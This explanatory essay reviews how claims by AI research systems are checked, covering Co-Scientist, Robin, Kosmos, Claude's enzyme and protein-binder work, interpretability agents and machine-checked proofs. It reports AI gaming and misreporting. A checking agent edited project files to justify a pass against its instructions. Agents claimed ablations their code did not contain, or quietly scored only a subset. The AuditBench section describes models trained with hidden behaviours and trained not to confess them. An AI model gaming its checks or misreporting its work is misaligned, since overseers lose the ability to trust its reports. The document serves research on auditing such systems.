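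According to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, José Penadés and his colleagues there had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years when Google approached them. They gave the system a question they had already answered in experiments they had not published. Its top-ranked hypothesis, produced within two days, matched the group's finding that cf-PICIs use the tails of many different phages, which lets them enter more species.

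This resembles a blind test, because the system could not have read an unpublished result. But it did have the same group's 2023 paper, which reported that these elements take tails from phages. The researchers then thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and they later discovered that its shells also pick up tails floating outside. Co-Scientist therefore already had most of the answer, and it may have reached the rest by ignoring the researchers' assumption that the tails had to come from the same cell.

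A suggestion to ignore the mistaken assumption could have saved the group time if it had come earlier, but it is a much smaller step than working out the mechanism from "minimal background information", which is how Gottweis and colleagues describe the task. We also cannot estimate how often the system would be right from one question, chosen by people who knew the answer. CASP can provide that estimate for protein structures because it scores predictions for dozens of targets in each round, including the failures.

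### Robin's candidate for macular degeneration

Robin comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. Ghareeb and Chang (2025), in *Robin*, describe how it connects agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The work then went through a cycle:

1. Robin read the literature and proposed a way to treat the disease.
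2. It proposed drugs and an experiment to test them.
3. People ran the experiment.
4. Robin analysed the results and used them to propose further drugs and experiments.

Robin proposed helping the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensitive part of the eye that swallow and digest worn-out material from their neighbours, a process called phagocytosis. The cycle led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for another eye disease, glaucoma. In a follow-up experiment that Robin proposed, treated cells made more use of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

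The evidence comes from laboratory-grown cells, which swallowed more material, a process called phagocytosis, when treated with ripasudil. The 2025 paper reported no tests on animals or patients. Robin had also proposed that more phagocytosis would help, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would slow the disease. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against mistaking a proposal that is ready for experiments for a broader discovery.

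Ghareeb and Chang describe Robin both as "semi-autonomous" and as the first AI system to discover and validate a drug candidate autonomously. "Semi-autonomous" fits better, since people did the bench work. Ghareeb and Chang also write that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. But other researchers could still have linked the same class of drugs to phagocytosis, in which case Robin would have had less to work out.

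### How often Kosmos was right

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, built Kosmos to analyse data that scientists already have. Kosmos does no bench work. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and many agents analyse the data and read papers in parallel, sharing what they find through a common record. Kosmos then writes a report in which each statement links to its source.

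To find out how reliable these reports are, the company asked outside scientists to check 102 statements. *Kosmos* (2025) gives the results by kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable at interpretation, which means saying what the data and papers together imply. Scientists would most like help with this, and it is also the hardest part to check. Of 19 interpretive statements, 11 were correct (about 58%), but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

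The scientists could mark a statement as supported, refuted or unsure. The company then reviewed the "unsure" answers. If a statement was unclear, the company clarified it or added information, then asked for a definite verdict. Readers of a Kosmos report don't get this help. The scientists also judged whether statements were accurate, not whether they were new. According to the paper, three of the seven discoveries it presents match findings in unpublished or preprinted manuscripts that Kosmos did not look up during its run. Kosmos could still have recalled findings from a preprint, because its underlying language models could have seen it in training.

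### Claude and the ART enzymes

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's biologists set the goal of finding unusual systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins.

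Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, explains that one agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it. While looking at the DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, one agent reported that it had spotted repeats "by eye". It went on to check how many there were, whether any known system had similar ones and whether earlier papers mentioned them. The system, which Anthropic named ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 similar DNA segments. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

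People did the laboratory work and found that cells read the row of repeats into separate short RNAs. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless told the UN Security Council that the finding, though preliminary, might be a new gene-editing mechanism. He also noted that a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar but distinct system.

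Part of the system was already in the literature. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 study that described a reverse transcriptase of this kind, and the non-coding DNA beside it, in a phage called MarsHill. Anthropic acknowledged that biologists knew of the enzyme, but claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats, connect them with the partner gene and treat all three as one system.

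Four days after the announcement, The New York Times reported an objection from Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, in a story also carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek* adds that the team had studied these enzymes for four years, had used Anthropic's models regularly for three, and had not published its findings. Mestre wanted to know whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's work.

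Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to users' conversations. If this is true, Mestre's findings could not have reached the agents through Anthropic. But outsiders cannot confirm it, because only the company can inspect its training data and access records.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic offer two further pieces of evidence that Claude saw the repeats in the sequence in front of it. They write that the session transcripts show Claude finding the system by examining the DNA directly, and they traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Neither finding rules out that training had made the model more likely to regard this family of enzymes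 as interesting.

The phage DNA is in public databases, so two groups could easily have found the same repeats separately. In that case, Mestre's unpublished work and Claude's finding would be independent checks on each other. If Claude had learned from Mestre's team, the agreement would add no evidence, but nothing made public so far shows that Claude did.

### Protein designs that outside laboratories tested

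Anthropic had published stronger laboratory evidence a month earlier, on a narrower task. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how the company asked Claude to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein.

Anthropic's staff selected the targets and wrote a long prompt with instructions on protein design. Claude then chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran protein design programs, refined the results and selected the final designs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they attached. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 attached, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets with usable results. Anthropic puts the usual success rate at 10% to 15%, while Claude's ranged from about 23% to 35%, depending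 on the model and the set-up.

This evidence is better than what Co-Scientist or Robin offers in that there were many tests, the laboratories that ran them did not build the system, and other designers' results are available for comparison. In Claude's best set-up, 40% of its designs for the protein RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7% in a public competition, and its top-ranked design attached more tightly than the winning entry. On another target, none of Claude's 90 designs was confirmed to attach.

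The comparison with other designers is rough because Anthropic calculated the usual rate from a public collection of other people's projects, which had different targets and resources. Adaptyv, which describes Claude's skill as "expert level", also sells the testing service Anthropic used. But Anthropic has published the designs and measurements, so other laboratories can repeat the tests.

Recall was a risk here too, because many of the targets are standard ones with published binders. Anthropic added two proteins from recent competitions that it considered new and required Claude to check that every design was original, so Claude did part of the novelty checking itself. Claude could also read papers on protein design, so some of its success may come from using methods that had worked for others. That matters less for binders than for the phage-tail hypothesis, since a new binder is useful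 even if Claude borrowed the method.

### What proposing and testing cost

In these projects, proposing took hours or days, and testing usually took much longer:

| Project | Proposing | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, phage tails | Two days | Laboratory experiments on a question the group had pondered for over ten years |
| Claude, ART enzymes | 21.5 hours | People have detected the RNAs but not yet shown that the enzyme works |
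| Claude, protein binders | 24 hours for one target, or 48 hours for a whole set | Weeks at outside laboratories |

The search for ART took 949 agent sessions, and the longest binder runs could use up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time. A company can run more agents to generate proposals whenever it can pay for the computing, but whether it can test more of them depends on the kind of test the question needs. Adaptyv has automated its binding test, so testing more than a thousand designs was practical. Testing whether a drug helps leukaemia patients takes clinical trials, and Gottweis and colleagues call even large-scale laboratory validation of their system's proposals infeasible.

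When tests are expensive, experts have to spend time choosing which proposals to test. Oncologists read 30 proposals from Co-Scientist to find five worth testing. Claude's agents narrowed 3,564 candidate partner families to 19 reports, which people then had to review. Google says in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* that it will offer Co-Scientist to researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation, so there will be more proposals to choose from. Anthropic observes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, such as mathematics.

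AI may also reduce the work of interpreting measurements. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's analysis of one chemical sample. Claude processed two kinds of measurement in about 20 minutes each and put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. When interpreting a follow-up measurement, it first reported that four peaks had disappeared when only two had. It caught the mistake itself, and its correction matched the laboratory's own analysis.

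Checking whether a finding is new also takes work. Co-Scientist can search only open-access papers, which contain few reports of failed experiments, so somebody may have already tried and dropped an idea it proposes as new. A thorough literature search would catch some of these cases, but it would not have found Mestre's four years of work on the ART enzymes, which his team had not published.

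## How the findings of AI interpretability agents are checked

When an agent proposes a drug or a new enzyme, testing it may take months of laboratory work. Interpretability agents study neural networks, so they can run an experiment on a computer in minutes. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field a "dream problem" for research agents because anyone with a network and some computing power can test a claim about what causes the network's behaviour. Tan also said that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their reports. Researchers have few explanations known to be correct to compare those reports with, so they have tried several other kinds of check.

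### Predicting when a component is active

The best-known automated check began at OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to explain the neurons of GPT-2 and to score the explanations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text, along with how active a neuron was on them, and writes a description of what the neuron responds to.
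2. Working from the description, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activity.

The score is the correlation between the two:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activity on token i, pᵢ is the predicted activity, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Predictions score 1 if they are perfect and about 0 if they are unrelated to the real activity.

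OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title, reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even a high score reflects only a correlation. A neuron that is active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and the same description would get the same score in either case. Researchers still use the measure. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for explaining neurons, defines its score the same way.

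Some ways of scoring also reward descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active on the first three.

| Description | Share of active pictures that fit the description | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
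|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do either. It is the only score by which "pet" is the single best description. Many studies have shown people only the inputs that activate a neuron most and asked whether the description fits. This amounts to using the first column of scores, where "animal" does as well as "pet".

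Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. In one test they randomly removed half of the correct labels for a concept, in the other they added extra labels, and each time they checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both. Correlation passed, but the 2023 version of it failed because its sample is biased, combining the passages that activate the neuron most with some random ones.

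The test material can also give away the answers. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores explanations of features in GPT-2 small and other networks, with results from a cheaper scoring method called fuzzing. A language model sees a description and some short passages in which certain tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature, the most active token was exactly in the middle, because the software had cut the passage around it. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. The measure was

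balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active passages answered "yes" + share of inactive passages answered "no")

The rule scored 0.979, while the language models that had used the descriptions scored 0.838.

The exact figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia does not store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. When the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of 1,001 runs. But a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and it does not depend on which version was used. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely chose the wrong answer in the few cases where the middle token indicated it.

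So the old scores may partly reflect the quality of the explanations, but a high score on these passages is poor evidence that an explanation is good. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. He also showed that better test passages are possible. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity of 49 features. The correlation fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the features.

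### High scores on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the usual procedure on networks with nothing to explain. They took the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and made copies with random parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the originals and the copies. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that breaks down a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

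The scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smaller ones. As a control, the team replaced the input to a trained network with fresh random noise for every token, and the scores were near chance. The method therefore gives high scores to untrained networks, though not to everything.

The descriptions of the random networks can be accurate, because their features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which is easy to describe. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained networks but not in the random ones. A high score shows that a description fits a feature's activity, but not that training produced the feature or that the network uses it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same procedure on a random copy of the network for comparison.

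Researchers still commonly use scores of this kind as evidence that a network is interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for the neurons of a network designed to be easy to understand and 0.605 for those of a conventional network that predicts text equally well. Guessing would give 0.5. This is good evidence that the first network's neurons are easier to describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cautions more generally that explanations in ordinary language are especially prone to false positives, because people can think of many plausible stories for any behaviour after the fact.

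Some researchers check instead whether a description contains enough information to reconstruct the network's internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can pass this test and still make a false claim about the state. Testing that claim requires altering the state and seeing whether the network responds as the description predicts.

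### Comparing agents with published explanations

Interpretability agents can run such interventions themselves, so a check has to judge their conclusions about whole circuits as well as their descriptions of single neurons. One option is to give agents a problem that people have already solved. Haklay and colleagues did this with the agent they built on Claude Opus 4.1, using six circuits from the literature:

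| Task | Network | Components the agent analysed | Groups in the published analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name completion | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Which box holds an object | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

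The agent explained each component separately, and Claude then grouped the components by function. OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as judge, read each of the agent's explanations and picked the published description that fit it best.

The agent did fairly well, though it usually did not match the experts completely. The judge had only two to seven descriptions to choose from, so a vague explanation could match by luck. A much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it explain each component in one go. Haklay and colleagues point out that the comparison scores only the final answer, so the agent got no credit for forming hypotheses and designing new sentences to test them.

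They then re-examined the answers they had been treating as correct. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token got the highest weight in only 42% of cases. The agent was scored lower for disagreeing with a description that may be wrong, or at least incomplete.

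The agent may also have gained marks for things it remembered. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 name circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by number and described their jobs, including the Name Movers. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit, so its marking was not independent of the published answer. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. On other tasks, it could guess an explanation close to the published one without recalling the paper. CASP's blind tests avoid the problem of remembered answers because the protein structures are still unpublished.

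To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the team gradually replaced its evidence with noise:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If Claude were only recalling the paper, it would do equally well with useless evidence. Its accuracy changed little as the noise increased to α = 0.7, then dropped sharply. So memory cannot explain all of its performance, although it may have filled in some of what was missing at lower noise levels. The team ran this test only on the name task.

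They also proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the network. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it passes on, and the team exchanged each set separately. They defined the distance between two heads as

d = ½ (√J₁ + √J₂)

where J₁ and J₂ measure how much the network's predictions change after each exchange. Given these distances, a good grouping puts similar heads together and different heads apart. For each head, let a be its average distance to the heads in its own group and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The standard silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is between −1 and 1, and the score for a grouping is the average over its heads.

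The team tried this on the five tasks in the table other than completing a later year. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the experts'. The agent's best attempt beat the experts in three of the five tasks, but that was the best of 15 attempts. In four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones.

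This check covers only part of an explanation, because an agent could group the right heads and describe their shared job wrongly without affecting the score. When two different heads are exchanged, other heads might also compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small, and make the two look interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

### Rerunning the work

An agent's report can also be wrong about what the agent did. Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to catch such cases. It is a set of agents, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that work through a checklist covering three questions:

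- **Coherence:** Does the code do what the plan describes, and do the results support the conclusions?
- **Reproducibility:** Does the code run, and does another agent get the same results without seeing the report?
- **Generalisability:** Does the finding hold for a different network, new data or a related task?

The team applied MechEvalAgent to 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten by repeating published studies and ten by working on open questions. The other ten were code that people had written for their own papers. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The standard was strict, since an item had to pass in all three of MechEvalAgent's runs. Many failures had mundane causes, such as missing software packages.

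Other problems affected the conclusions. In a project on acronyms, the agent calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples without saying so. That score was 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full dataset. In a project on the name task, the agent wrote that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the network's performance, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name on average. In a third project, ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

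Three of the researchers went through the same checklists by hand, one person per project, and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the items. Agreement dropped to about 45% when MechEvalAgent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it.

| Failures found by | Number |
|---|---|
| Both people and MechEvalAgent | 67 |
| People only | 20 |
| MechEvalAgent only | 51 |

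Agreement is lower when only failures are counted. People and MechEvalAgent both reported the same 67 of the 138 failures, slightly under half. The people took 2.2 hours per project on average and were more likely than MechEvalAgent to miss failures that showed up only when the code ran, but they were better at judging what a number meant. In one project, they noticed that the effect an agent reported for a neuron came from a single translation task, not from the average over all of them.

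It is harder to tell how far to trust MechEvalAgent itself, and Tan conceded in his talk that "we also do not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent". In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and restrictions on file access mostly stopped this. The people who judged its work were on the team that built it. Bai, Holtzman and Tan wrote in *MechEvalAgent* (2025), an earlier blog post, that the replication used the same model in a new session. That is a weak independent check, because the same model may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way twice.

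Rerunning an experiment also doesn't show whether a different explanation would fit the results equally well. For example, repeating the growth experiments would not have revealed Adam's probable mistake about the gene YIL033C.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can also score agents on whether they find a planted behaviour, one that the researchers deliberately trained into a network.

 

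*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such networks, made from Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or being sceptical whenever somebody mentions a specific law to regulate AI. The team planted each behaviour by training some networks on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the networks not to confess.

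The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a network, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the network's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if a language model judged any of the guesses to be right. The team ran it 16 times for each network and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
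| A second model writes many texts for the network to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model writes prompts, and the network continues them as the user | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings that the network's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the network's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools do not look inside the network. The five that do gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on networks trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on networks given the stronger training.

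A sparse autoencoder did help in one case, where the agent had to find a network's bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs without it and in eight with it, after seeing features related to AI governance and asking about AI policy. But two of the tools that only use text succeeded in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes the tool misled it, as when adjusting networks for honesty made them report faults they did not have. In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not see what it meant. For example, one network cheated on programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the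 agent kept asking general coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

This is the closest of the checks on agents to CASP, since the organisers know the answer and the agent does not. But it tests whether the agent found a behaviour, which an agent can do without making any mechanistic claim. The scoring also ignores wrong guesses, whereas in a real audit nobody could say which of the ten guesses was right. The planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of narrow training leaves traces that other researchers have read from a network's activity. The main results also come from one base model, and nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best resembles how a future model might acquire one.

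### Several explanations for one network

All these checks would be easier to interpret if only one explanation could pass them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is true, using networks small enough to try every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

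There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. Two of them are:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

An explanation has to specify which operations the network performs and which neurons perform them. Researchers can start with the operations or with the neurons, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

Researchers looked for circuits in a tiny network by removing parts of it and keeping every remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations consistent with the neurons' activity, and found an average of about 536. In total, this gave more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

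Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out the steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 matches in which the outputs always agreed, including some for each algorithm. So even intervening on the network did not settle which algorithm it used.

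As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations, but not to one.

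Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because many are equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test, and making the tests stricter by also requiring a reason for leaving out each part of the network. The completeness test on the GPT-2 name circuit had a similar purpose to these stricter tests.

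Whether it matters that conflicting explanations can pass the same checks depends on what people want the explanation for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. People who only want to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. That isn't enough for finding out which algorithm the network uses, because two agents could give conflicting answers that both pass.

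These are toy networks, and the result may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should have to show why.

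## Machine-checked proofs about neural networks

None of the checks on interpretability agents amounts to a proof that a kernel could check regardless of who wrote it. To get such a proof about a neural network, someone first has to state a claim about the network mathematically. This is possible in principle because a trained network is a formula with fixed numbers, and a few groups have tried.

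### Networks that pick the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head and no MLP blocks. The networks started from different random starting points and trained on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, they give the right answer 99.92% of the time.

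The theorems have the form

accuracy ≥ b

where accuracy is the share of all possible inputs that the network gets right, and b is a number such as 0.95. Every input counts equally, including those the network never saw in training.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to any network of this design, never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. The second is that calculation run on one network, which produces b. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so the team measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in it. Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem has a similar structure.

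### Why checking every input does not scale

The simplest calculation runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. With a vocabulary of v tokens and inputs of length k, there are vᵏ inputs. Here that is

64⁴ = 16,777,216

which a computer can handle. Each extra number in the list multiplies the total by 64, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies the number of four-number lists by 16. For lists of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or roughly 2⁷⁰ times the cost of training GPT-3. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of only ten tokens.

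### How an explanation shortens the proof

The team used standard interpretability methods to work out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the list contains 40 once and 39 three times, the 40 gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

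The first shortcut uses only part of this explanation. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than repeating the most harmful of them. So the proof only has to cover lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number is treated separately because the network gives its answer at that position. This leaves at most about a million cases (64³ × 4), and the program reuses much of the arithmetic between them. The number of operations falls from about 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵, a factor of four million.

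The bound also falls, from 99.92% to 95.3%, because the proof assumes the worst case for anything it does not check. Wang and colleagues switched off parts of GPT-2 small by replacing each part's output with an average. Gross and colleagues instead replaced the unexplained parts with the values that would most reduce the network's performance, which they call pessimal ablation.

The same method works on longer lists:

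| Numbers in the list | Possible inputs | Average accuracy | Accuracy the shorter proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 million | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 1.1 billion | 99.9% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 99.9% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 99.5% | 88.4% |

For the longer lists, the team estimated the true accuracy from samples because there were too many inputs to run them all. The proof for lists of 20 numbers took less than two minutes.

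### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group, because the head gives them all little weight, and assume the worst about the group as a whole. The team tried 102 proof strategies on the four-number networks. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
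|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Most of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The averaging trick addresses a common reason that proofs give loose bounds. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1, because it lets y be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. The trick moves the term that depends on y from one part to the other before taking the worst case, so the two contributions cancel. The team knew where to apply it because the explanation showed which parts of the network barely depend on which inputs.

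A bound is evidence for an explanation only if the proof is short, since checking every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The relationship was moderate. For the type of proof where it was clearest, how closely a network's attention followed the simple pattern of giving larger numbers more weight accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

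A wrong explanation cannot produce a false theorem, because the general argument holds for any network of this design. If the explanation is wrong, the calculation returns a low number.

A kernel could not check the published proofs from start to finish, because the paper gives the general arguments but not the record of each calculation. The arguments also concern exact numbers, whereas computers round, and the team left rounding for later work. The Flyspeck proof handled rounding with interval arithmetic.

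### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and a simple pattern describes the finished table with only a small error. To shorten the proof further, the team tried describing each matrix with a simple pattern instead of multiplying the matrices together. Each description also had only a small error, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless.

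Ordinary sums behave similarly. A hundred errors of size 0.01 can add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but random errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short way to show this, and the problem gets worse with every layer. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, which would no longer be proofs.

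### Proofs as a test of explanations

Researchers have since used compact proofs mostly to grade explanations. AXRP's *40* (2025), a podcast interview with Jason Gross, presents them as a way to test whether interpretability works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a network and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound, and a simpler one gives a shorter calculation.

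The most informative test involved networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as performing one rotation of a square after another. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that two earlier studies claiming to understand such networks had missed much of their internal structure, and proposes a fuller explanation. Compact proofs gave good bounds for a large share of the networks. Many of the networks without good bounds turned out not to fit the explanation, so failures of the check often revealed real gaps in it.

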